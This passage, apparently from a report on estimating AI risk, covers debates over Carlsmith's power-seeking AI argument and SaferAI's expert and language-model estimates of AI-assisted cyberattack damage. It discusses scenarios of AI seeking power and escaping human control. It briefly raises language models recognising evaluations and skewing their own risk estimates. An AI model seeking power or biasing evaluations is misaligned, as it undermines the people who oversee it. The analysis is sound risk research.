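David Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the overall risk at 2% but, like the two analysts of the company network, would worry about different things. A list of totals would not show this difference. Wallace thinks APS systems are unlikely by 2070 but gives costly failures a 95% chance if the first three premises hold. The engineer expects the systems to arrive and expects people to catch problems early. If APS systems did arrive and their other estimates stayed the same, Wallace's total would rise to about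 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%.

Eli Lifland's total is six times Carlsmith's, but the two disagree only about premises 2 through 5. Both gave 65% for premise 1, which concerns when powerful AI will arrive, and 95% for premise 6. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly guess that Lifland expected powerful AI sooner.

The superforecasters' total is a fifth of Carlsmith's. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%, but their probabilities for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought it likely that companies would have strong reasons to build APS systems and would find safe ones much harder to make, but they did not expect the failures to become very large or permanent. Someone trying to persuade them would have to argue about recovery from accidents rather than the pace of AI progress.

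The sixth column shows a different kind of disagreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave premise 6 a probability of only 50% because he thought the values of uncontrolled AI systems might be just subtly wrong, or even better than human values. Christian Tarsney thought that in some of these scenarios people should have handed over power anyway. No event could settle whether they are right, so forecasting skill is of limited help. Carlsmith made a similar point about the superforecasters' 40%.

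David Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, mainly because of his figures for premises 3 and 5. Replacing those two figures with Carlsmith's would raise his total to 0.7%. Thorstad wanted a positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that people would lose power permanently. The figures can also reveal a misunderstanding. Another anonymous reviewer gave premise 6 a probability far below 0.1%, apparently after misreading it.

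The reviewers in the table agreed most about incentives, with everyone except Thorstad between 50% and 90%. This may be partly because reviewers who had read Carlsmith's probabilities changed only the ones they felt strongly about. Four reviewers gave exactly his figure of 80%, and Aschenbrenner's figures for premises 2, 3 and 4 all match Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith's total may have influenced people too. The background material for FRI's 2022 tournament quoted it, and one participant suspected that forecasters had therefore treated it as the most pessimistic respectable view and had not wanted to give a higher estimate.

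Other researchers have used Carlsmith's premises in a way that doesn't depend on his 5% estimate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its own claims to the premises, so that readers can see which step each body of evidence supports.

### Does a long chain make the risk look too small?

Nate Soares, a reviewer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI, put the risk at more than 77%. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021) praised the report's reasoning but argued that its method tends to give answers that are much too low. He pointed out that people who want to seem reasonable tend to put each uncertain step near 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.6%, while three multiply to 12.5%, so the answer depends on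 how finely the argument is divided. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

The arithmetic is correct if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have occurred, but people find that hard to do. Suppose that society is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and has three safeguards. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time in a careful society and 90% of the time in a careless one. Someone who doesn't know which kind of society it is would give each safeguard a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But if the first safeguard fails, society is probably careless, so the second has an 82% chance of failing. If that fails as well, the third has an 89% chance. The probability that all three fail is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%. Multiplying the 50% figures wrongly treats the failures as independent, as a reactor analyst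 does when they overlook that the same mechanic services both pumps.

Carlsmith had anticipated the problem. He asked for each probability assuming the earlier premises were true. In an appendix, he also shortened the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, almost the same as before. But he had tried to make the two versions consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps, so the short version was not an independent check.

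He also restated the argument as a list of ways humanity could survive. Soares replied that this does not help, because any one item on the list would be enough. He suggested instead a chain in which several things must all go right. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and competent researchers (60%). These illustrative figures give a 22.5% chance of survival.

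In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith objected that people could survive without all three. He argued that some claims do require many things to happen. Someone who predicts that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should multiply the probabilities. In his view, an argument divides naturally into a certain number of steps, and the person making it has to find them. A single cause that drives several steps should be its own premise. Carlsmith thought the AI argument needs at least two or three steps: powerful AI arrives, making it safe is difficult, and people fail.

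Carlsmith is right that using fewer steps doesn't by itself fix the bias, since a single guess at the total can hide how many things have to happen. But his six premises do not include a shared cause such as general carelessness, which would affect at least the fourth and fifth. He agreed that it was worth looking for such causes and said he hoped to do so.

The reviewers' figures hint at the size of the bias. Soares gave 77% using three steps and 69% using six, although he was trying to avoid this bias. Daniel Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while their median for the whole argument was 1%. In each case the longer calculation gives the lower number. However, the product of several medians need not match any one person's view, and Kokotajlo's higher overall estimate may include catastrophes that do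 not fit the six premises.

The exchange was more productive when it turned to premise 5. Soares doubted that AI would often be capable of doing $1 trillion of damage without also being capable of killing everyone. If few systems fall in between, premise 5 should be close to certain once premise 4 is true. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking of revising his figure for that reason. They also disagreed about how people would react to a limited disaster. Soares expected them to waste the warning, as he thought they had with COVID-19. Carlsmith cited the strong public reaction to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and expected bans and international action if an AI killed 50 million people. Soares granted that such an event might be enough but thought it unlikely, because he expected few AIs to be able to do that much damage without being able to kill everyone.

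The product may also be too low because catastrophes can happen in other ways. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that does not fit every premise, such as systems that people deploy by accident. He leaves out disasters in which people misuse AI. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay contest entry, assumes that AGI arrives by 2070 and puts the chance of catastrophe through loss of control at about 6%, but the chance of any AGI-related catastrophe at about 12%. A reader who took Carlsmith's 5% for the whole risk from AI would be falsely reassured, though he states the limits of his estimate clearly.

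### Should governments rely on these probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any such estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster might justify one to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, known as a reference class. Insurers do this when they estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the classes that people have proposed for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, because none of them bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to use a tested theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from thousands of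 small impacts and use physics to estimate how large a dangerous one would be. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting figures as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

They add that a good record on other questions would not help, because exaggerating very small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never says less than 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show reliably that the other is better. The number is this large because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both almost equally, and roughly a thousand questions about events with a true probability below 1% would be enough. Even that would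 be hard to achieve, since IARPA's four-year tournament had only about 500 questions of all kinds.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly about legitimacy. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by stopping companies from releasing models openly, owes those people a reason they could reasonably accept. They do not think a guess qualifies, even a sincere one by an expert.

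A common reply is that governments cannot avoid the question. Carlsmith writes that people's actions often "express 'bets'" about the future even when the people make no forecast. Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion, and a $10 billion safety programme would cut the chance of that catastrophe by a tenth. The programme is worth its cost if the chance without it is above 0.1%. A government that turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower, unless it doubts that the programme would work or objects to it for other reasons.

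This reply shows that refusing to estimate does not make a decision neutral, but it does not show that anyone's estimate is good. It is a weaker answer to the point about legitimacy, since a government may be unable to justify a bet to the people who pay for it, even if it cannot avoid betting. Still, the example shows that a government may only need to know whether the risk is above or below a threshold. Every total in the reviewers' table except Thorstad's is above 0.1%, so most of the reviewers could support the programme without agreeing on an estimate.

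Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that would help across a wide range of estimates and do no harm if the risk is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader of the essay fairly objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor can still put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, but that is a political principle and gives no information about the size of the risk.

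Another reader raised a problem that applies even to accurate figures. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and engineers were sure to deflect it, the probability of disaster would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be absurd. Estimates of AI risk likewise include the precautions the forecaster expects people to take. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 already allows for companies and governments responding to earlier accidents. Policymakers need to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, which the total alone does not show. Separate premises help somewhat, because policymakers can ask which of them the measure would affect.

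Most of this criticism does not apply to the benefits of the estimation process. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to academic forecasting of existential risk. They accept that it may help companies, and they want forecasters to publish their evidence and methods along with their numbers, as Carlsmith did. The discovery that Wallace and the engineer have opposite reasons for saying 2% does not depend on whether 2% is right.

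Their argument, however, affects any ranking of the premises. The figures for premises 3 to 5 are based on no more data than the total, so the table is better evidence of what the reviewers think than of which premise is weakest. Premise 1, by contrast, resembles the forecasts of AI milestones that Narayanan and Kapoor consider feasible, although they warn that terms like AGI are hard to define. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI by then, and Carlsmith wondered whether the difference in definitions could justify so large a gap.

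### Measuring evidence and ignorance separately

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to give up these numbers, while Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes adding others in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He argues that a probability does not separate randomness from ignorance. People know what is on the faces of a fair die, even though they can't predict how it will land. With AI, they are mostly ignorant of what the possible outcomes are.

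Lohn imagines a die with only three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief. At most four faces can have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two figures is due to ignorance about the hidden faces. Someone who had to give a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

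The same method can show how a 25% chance of AI catastrophe could mean two very different things. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it.

| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star on the die | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert with full knowledge | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
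| Expert with almost none | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

A policymaker who heard only "25%" could not tell the two experts apart. The last figure in the table also depends on how the second expert divides the ignorance between the two outcomes. An equal split would give a probability of about 50%. Lohn shows that FRI's worried experts and sceptics could have the same degree of Belief in a catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it and how much they do not know. He does not think this is likely, given the reasons they gave, but their probabilities alone cannot rule it out.

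The method also includes rules for combining experts' judgments. Suppose expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe, expert B is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined evidence fails to support a catastrophe only if A's and B's evidence are both worthless, which has a probability of 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. Their combined Belief is therefore 32%, higher than either expert's own. Neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, so its Plausibility is 100%.

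Suppose instead that A is 85% certain of no catastrophe and B is 80% certain. Their agreement on catastrophe has a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

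The same starting figures of 15% and 20% can lead to a combined Belief of 32% or of about 4%, depending on what the experts meant by the remainder, which is a good reason to ask them. Analysts can also change the result considerably by choosing a different rule, which Lohn acknowledges is an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume independent evidence, but AI experts have often read the same papers. For that case he suggests logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average and does not count shared evidence twice.

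Lohn does not claim that the new figures would be more accurate. He calls both kinds of figure "attempts to quantify the unknowable" and had not yet seen anyone apply Belief and Plausibility to AI risk. He wants to help people think and communicate more clearly, so he recommends the method mainly for the benefits of the process. He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Experts could usefully answer both of these added questions in words.

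Lohn also suggests that high Plausibility figures might motivate more aggressive policy. That use of the figures could mislead people, because anything that nobody understands has a high Plausibility. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a baseless forecast was that aliens would land within ten years, and someone who claimed to know nothing about aliens would have to give that forecast a Plausibility of 100%.

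## Models of AI-assisted cyberattack

Carlsmith's reviewers had little data behind their probabilities. Cyberattacks are easier to model numerically, because criminals carry them out every day, and police forces and security companies record some of the damage. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing AI risk, chose cyberattacks for one of the first detailed attempts to estimate harm from AI. It published the work in three papers in December 2025.

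*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives four reasons why building a risk model has value "even before quantification". Researchers can see how separate AI tests relate to the same harm, and how several abilities might be dangerous together even if none is alone. They can also find the largest uncertainties and the steps where attackers are most likely to fail. A diagram would be enough for the first two, but the last two need at least rough figures, because a list of steps does not show which one is hardest. SaferAI had made the general claim earlier in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025).

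In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) advise readers not to base decisions on the exact figures they report. They think the models can already help compare risks and set priorities.

### Nine kinds of attack

SaferAI sorted attacks by attacker, target and method, which gave 560 possible combinations. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, the researchers removed near-duplicates and unrealistic cases, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They favoured attacks that had been common and that AI might make easier. The levels in the table come from a RAND scale that runs from amateur attempts (1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (5).

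| Level of attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Businesses with money or data | Fraudulent emails |
| 2 | Businesses with money or data | Data theft and extortion |
| 2 | Businesses with money or data | Theft of login details for resale |
| 3 | Businesses with money or data | Flooding a service so that nobody can use it |
| 3 | Small companies | Ransomware |
| 3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
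| 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage |
| 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage |
| 5 | Governments and defence firms | Espionage |

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimate the expected damage per year in dollars:

risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected annual damage is 50 × 20 × 0.1 × $200,000, or $20 million.

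An attack's chance of success is itself the product of the chances of its steps. The researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 headings, and kept only the steps whose failure would end the attack. They then asked for the chance that each step succeeds if the one before it did. An attack with three steps whose chances are 80%, 50% and 25% succeeds 10% of the time.

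The researchers first set values for these factors in a world where attackers get no useful help from AI, mostly with data from before criminals widely used it. These data are poor because attackers do not publish their failures, victims often hide their losses, and sources give widely different values for the same statistic. One specialist reviewed each of these baseline models. To test whether such reviews catch errors, the researchers sent one reviewer 12 probabilities with supporting reasons. They had deliberately falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. One reviewer is a very small sample, but the test shows that an expert can find fault with a single written figure, which would be much harder if they saw only a total.

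### Estimating what AI adds

Murray and colleagues then had to connect the abilities of AI systems to each factor. They considered more than 20 benchmarks, or sets of test problems, and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, whose difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and had an expert check part of the result.

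They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For every factor, they asked experts to imagine attackers with an AI that could solve a given task and all easier ones, but usually failed at harder ones. They then asked, for example, how likely the attackers would be to complete a step, or how many groups would try. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

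The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each made up to 50 such estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They worked alone, discussed their answers in an online meeting led by superforecasters, then estimated everything again. SaferAI puts the cost at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks. At that rate, all nine scenarios would cost $90,000 and take well over a year if done one after another.

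To combine the answers, the researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. The chain of arrows starts at the benchmark scores and ends at the yearly damage. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times, which is called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a distribution of damages instead of one figure.

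Using only one expert's answers in each run affects the estimate. Suppose an optimist expects 50 groups and a 10% success rate, while a pessimist expects 150 groups and 30%. With 20 attempts per group and $200,000 per success, as before, the optimist's total is $20 million and the pessimist's is $180 million, for an average of $100 million. Averaging each factor first would give 100 groups and 20%, or only $80 million, because the calculation would no longer reflect that the same person gave both high figures.

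### Which step stops the attacker?

SaferAI measures bottlenecks by the surprisal of each step, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that an attacker gets past it. A step that succeeds 25% of the time has twice the surprisal of one that succeeds 50% of the time, since passing it is as likely as passing two 50% steps in a row. The surprisals of all the steps add up to the surprisal of the whole attack, so each step's share of the total can be expressed as a percentage.

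In this invented example, AI helps attackers only with the third step.

| | Chance without AI | Share of surprisal | Chance with AI | Share of surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 80% | 10% | 80% | 18% |
| Second step | 50% | 30% | 50% | 54% |
| Third step | 25% | 60% | 70% | 28% |

The second step becomes the main bottleneck, although its difficulty hasn't changed. The shares must add up to 100%, so when one step gets easier, the shares of the others rise.

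A defence can reduce risk more at a step where attackers usually succeed than at the biggest bottleneck. Suppose a company whose attackers don't use AI could buy a measure that cuts their chance of success at any one step to 20%. Using it on the third step, the biggest bottleneck, would lower the attack's overall chance of success from 10% to 8%. Using it on the first step, where attackers almost always succeed, would lower that chance to 2.5%. SaferAI therefore says some defenders may prefer to strengthen the bottlenecks and others the weak points.

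This measure doesn't require multiplying the probabilities by the number of attackers and the damage per attack. If everyone were wrong about the damage by a factor of ten, the shares would stay the same. This is a considerable advantage because the nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

### What the nine experts revealed

In the ransomware scenario, the order of the bottlenecks changed as AI improved. Without AI, attackers who had entered a network were more likely to fail at gaining more permissions than at spreading to other machines. With the best AI available in October 2025, they were more likely to fail at spreading. Getting into the network was the second-largest bottleneck in both cases, but it became relatively less important with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

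Estimated damage also rose much more steeply with scores on BountyBench than with scores on Cybench. This suggests that an AI company would learn more from BountyBench about how far its next model might help criminals. However, Murray and colleagues cannot say why the two differ. The experts may have found real software flaws more relevant than competition exercises, or the five BountyBench tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty, in which case the result would reflect the selection of tasks.

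The experts became less certain as the imagined AI became more capable. They had seen what existing systems could do, but had to guess about an AI that solved everything.

These findings all describe what nine experts believe, and some are more informative about cyberattacks than others. The widening uncertainty is a fact about the experts, though a useful one for anyone tempted to quote their median. The change in bottlenecks is a claim about attackers that could be false. It deserves some weight because the experts know how networks fail, but none of them had observed the most capable AI they were asked about. Participants also remarked that some benchmark tasks had little to do with the step they were estimating, and noticing this was a process benefit in the strict sense.

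Written estimates also let the organisers spot odd answers. One expert's value for attackers with AI was only a third of the value without it, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks. The organisers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as people might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts disagreed strongly with the group without being noticeably less certain. Those experts could still have been right, since the group's average may be wrong.

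### Language models as experts

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. They had it answer as five invented specialists, one of them the leader of a team that tests companies' defences by attacking them. A human expert checked the answers for implausible ones.

They also ran the language model on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the nine people. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% too low, the total damage, which is their product, would be too low by a factor of 37. In the actual comparison, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the model's.

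The language model sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one able to solve only an easier task. This contradicts the instructions, under which the more capable AI could solve both tasks. The human experts' totals rose steadily with task difficulty, but the experts had seen all the tasks together, which may have prompted them to give rising answers.

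By the language model's estimates, AI from October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for fraudulent emails. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, it reduced the damage. The language model's written reasons were that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. They calculate the mean of a quantity from its lowest, most likely and highest values:

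mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 5 to 100, with a mean of about 24. The language model then estimates that AI raises the most likely value to 12, with a range from 8 to 16 and a mean of 12. AI appears to halve the quantity on average, even though the most likely value went up, because the new range leaves out the small chance of a very high value.

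This is a serious problem for anyone comparing scenarios with the models, because whether AI seems to help spies may depend on how wide a range the language model happened to give. The researchers could trace the problem because they had recorded the ranges and reasons. A reader who saw only the nine totals would not have found it.

In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues raise another problem with using a language model to judge how dangerous language models are. As the models become more capable and better at recognising when someone is evaluating them, their estimates could become biased in ways that are hard to detect, especially where there are few real incidents to compare them with. Jackson and colleagues do not want to rule the method out, because qualified people are scarce and expensive. They recommend combining it with human oversight, and expect that policymakers may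 distrust the results even if they are accurate. SaferAI had found that the language model's answers resembled those of one group of human experts but not another, so the human standard of comparison is also uncertain.

### Would it be better to ask for the total?

In a 2026 online discussion of the project, a critic doubted that this multiplication improved on asking experts directly how much damage a new AI system would cause. The experts could try the system instead of imagining its abilities from a benchmark task. They could also consider factors the model omits, such as that criminals turn in large numbers to an attack that becomes very profitable, companies with heavy losses spend more on defence, and governments might intervene. The critic welcomed explicit models as a way for experts to explain their forecasts, but thought a model that omits these factors would produce a worse total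 than an expert who considers them.

SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to answer and to agree on. The critic considered this a bad reason. If experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, which the organisers have already decided for them. Nine people might agree that an attack succeeds 10% of the time and costs $200,000, but disagree widely about how many more criminals it will attract when it becomes easier. Agreement on the first two figures would then make the total look better supported than it is.

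SaferAI answered that people asked a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind, so some of their disagreement is only misunderstanding. This is plausible, and Kent's example of "a serious possibility" supports it. But *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* concedes that narrow questions can cause the same trouble. Experts may imagine different ways of completing each step, and the combined estimate may then not describe any attack that could actually happen. Dividing a step too finely can also leave out routes that an expert would have implicitly included.

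SaferAI also cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which people gave better estimates when a question was divided into parts, but acknowledged that these studies are old and may not apply to cyberattacks. It has not compared the two methods, and plans to use both, with the direct answers as a check on the model. That seems the right approach, because a gap between the two answers, like the one in Daniel Kokotajlo's figures for Carlsmith's argument, is a reason to look for something missing from the parts.

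The better defence of the detailed model is that it shows where the risk comes from, which a total does not. SaferAI also made this point, and the critic's objection mostly doesn't affect it because that objection is about the accuracy of the total. A company deciding what to protect can use an estimate of which step stops attackers, even if nobody knows the yearly damage to the whole economy. If the organisers had only asked the experts to name the hardest step, they would not have learned how much harder it was than the next one.

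### Attackers and defenders who react

The critic's examples also show a problem with treating the factors as independent. Each expert estimates every factor for the same level of AI, so the method allows for AI that both attracts more criminals and makes them more successful, but it ignores links between a single expert's uncertainties about those factors. Suppose one expert thinks two outcomes are equally likely: 50 groups with a 10% success rate, or 150 groups with a 30% success rate, because easier attacks attract more groups. The average damage is $100 million, as it was for the optimist and the pessimist. The simulation draws the two factors separately, so half the time it pairs a high value of one with a low value of the other. This lowers the average to $80 million and the chance of the worst case, $180 million, from a half to a quarter.

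SaferAI could add such links, but the experts would then have to estimate how strong each one is. Jackson and colleagues warn that these extra estimates may introduce more uncertainty than they remove. Adding other kinds of detail carries the same risk. They also report that workshop participants doubted that such sparse data justified complicated models, and thought that fine detail could give a false sense of accuracy.

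The models also hold defences fixed while AI improves. Murray and colleagues' reason is that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. That might justify ignoring better defences for a few months, but not for the whole period in which AI goes from solving one real software flaw in eight to solving all of them. Jackson and colleagues describe another Bayesian network that includes defensive measures. However, the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so it cannot easily represent attackers and defenders responding to each other over time.

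Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, either because they get around its safeguards or because they can download and modify the model. If a system's safeguards worked perfectly, it would add no risk. The researchers suggest adding a factor to their formula to represent the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They left it out because people still regularly defeat the safeguards.

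Some workshop participants thought that many current models give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a small share of the possible scenarios. SaferAI's estimates cover only nine attacks, and Murray and colleagues expect their method to underrate rare, very costly ones. But the estimates also assume fixed defences and unrestricted access, which makes them higher. Nobody knows which errors are larger, so a government should not treat SaferAI's totals as either a minimum or a maximum.

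### Coarser estimates for more kinds of risk

SaferAI's method is least suited to attacks that have not happened yet. It measures AI's effect by comparing risk with and without AI. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium-processing plant, the baseline is zero attackers and zero attempts, so there is nothing to multiply. An attack that nobody has thought of cannot be among the nine scenarios.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that puts coverage ahead of detail, on the grounds that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, specialised knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from known attacks.

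Assessors imagine each item at the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else constant, and ask what new harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis, although it does not measure where attackers fail. They also tell assessors to consider harm from dangerous capabilities, from poor performance at useful tasks, and from combinations of the two, such as an AI that is skilled at planning but poor at foreseeing side effects. Assessors then trace the steps from the AI to the harm, and work backwards from possible harms to find any they missed.

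The outcome is a report card with a band for the likelihood and severity of each harm, along with the evidence and assumptions behind it. A band may cover a factor of ten, such as 0.1% to 1%. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI has some dangerous capability, a 10% chance that someone would then misuse it, and a 4% chance that the misuse would cause serious harm. The product is 0.2%. Doubling the chance of misuse would raise it to 0.4%, which is in the same band.

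Bands hide small disagreements that the evidence could not resolve, but also the effect of a safeguard that halves the risk. They are better for deciding which of 50 dangers to examine than for choosing between two defences against one of them. SaferAI's method has the opposite strengths, so an organisation could sensibly use bands first and then build detailed models of the dangers that rank highest.

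Wisakanto and colleagues rely on process benefits even more than SaferAI does. Much of their argument is that existing assessments leave their assumptions undocumented and cover only dangers that people already talk about. A long list of prompts can help with both problems whether or not the bands are right. It could also produce hundreds of entries of little value, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calls the resulting choice of scenarios "potentially overwhelming".

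### Comparing the models with real attacks

SaferAI calls comparing its models with records of real attacks an essential next step, but has not yet done so. The comparison will be difficult because, as Jackson and colleagues note, databases of security flaws usually do not record whether AI played a part, and estimates of damage vary widely between sources. As criminals use AI more routinely, it will also become harder to find attacks made without AI to use as a baseline.

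Researchers may be able to check parts of a model sooner. In an uplift study, they give some novices an AI system, give others none, and compare how well they do at a task. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the difference with the one assumed in a risk model for the same step. SaferAI hopes to publish its predictions before such studies take place, which would let others score them like forecasts in a tournament. Researchers cannot study every kind of attacker this way, since they cannot recruit a state intelligence service for a randomized trial.

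Analysts can also build several models with different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank three possible safeguards in the same order, which may be all that a decision requires. The value of this agreement depends on whether the models are independent. If both use figures from the same language model, their results may agree because they contain the same mistakes.

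At least one of SaferAI's predictions concerns something that security companies already count. The researchers expect a large, visible increase in ransomware attacks that both lock and steal a victim's files once AI can solve every task in BountyBench. If AI reaches that level and the number of these attacks doesn't change, at least one estimate in the model was wrong. But criminals also change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI. Murray and colleagues mention one well-known group that used to do both and now increasingly just steals the data. If others follow, the count could fall even if AI helps attackers as much as the experts expected.

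## Risk figures in decisions about AI systems

SaferAI publishes estimates of the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks and advises readers not to base decisions on the exact figures. A company deciding whether to release a model may find that advice hard to follow because it needs some basis for its decision. False assurance causes harm at this stage, when someone acts on a figure or rating that looks better supported than it is.

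### How readers take precise figures

In *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer showed people exact and round answers to questions about quantities, such as "2,611 miles" and "2,600 miles". Participants judged the people who gave exact answers to be more confident. InvestmentNews, in *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, describes a second experiment, in which 163 people guessed the prices of goods. They saw suggestions from audience members, such as $60 or $63, and chose which members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred advisers who gave precise prices. A column from the Association for Psychological Science, *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, warns that charlatans could exploit this by adding digits.

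People have some reason to prefer precise estimates. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates that people made under uncertainty and found that the more precise ones tended to be more accurate. Precision misleads readers when the estimator has no grounds for it and they can't tell. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that precision may lose its appeal when it seems unwarranted, but someone outside an AI company will seldom know enough to notice that it is.

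The worst cases of false assurance, however, involved round figures. NASA's managers gave 1 in 100,000, and the reactor study's executive summary gave 1 in 5 billion. These figures reassured people because they were tiny, so watching for spurious decimals would not have helped a reader catch them.

Organisations sometimes leave out uncertainty for fear of losing trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a bare figure on a subject such as migration or global warming, and others read the figure with its uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical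 range.

Using words instead of numbers can also help a forecaster's credibility. In the experiments in *Cultivating credibility*, when an event that forecasters had given a low probability happened, those who had used a number kept more credibility than those who had used a word. If the event did not happen, those who had used words were seen as more credible. Catastrophes are rare, so a company that calls a risk "low" may gain credibility with every month that passes without one, whether or not the rating was right. But the experiments did not involve decisions about catastrophes, and the effects may differ when more is at stake.

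### A rating of "low"

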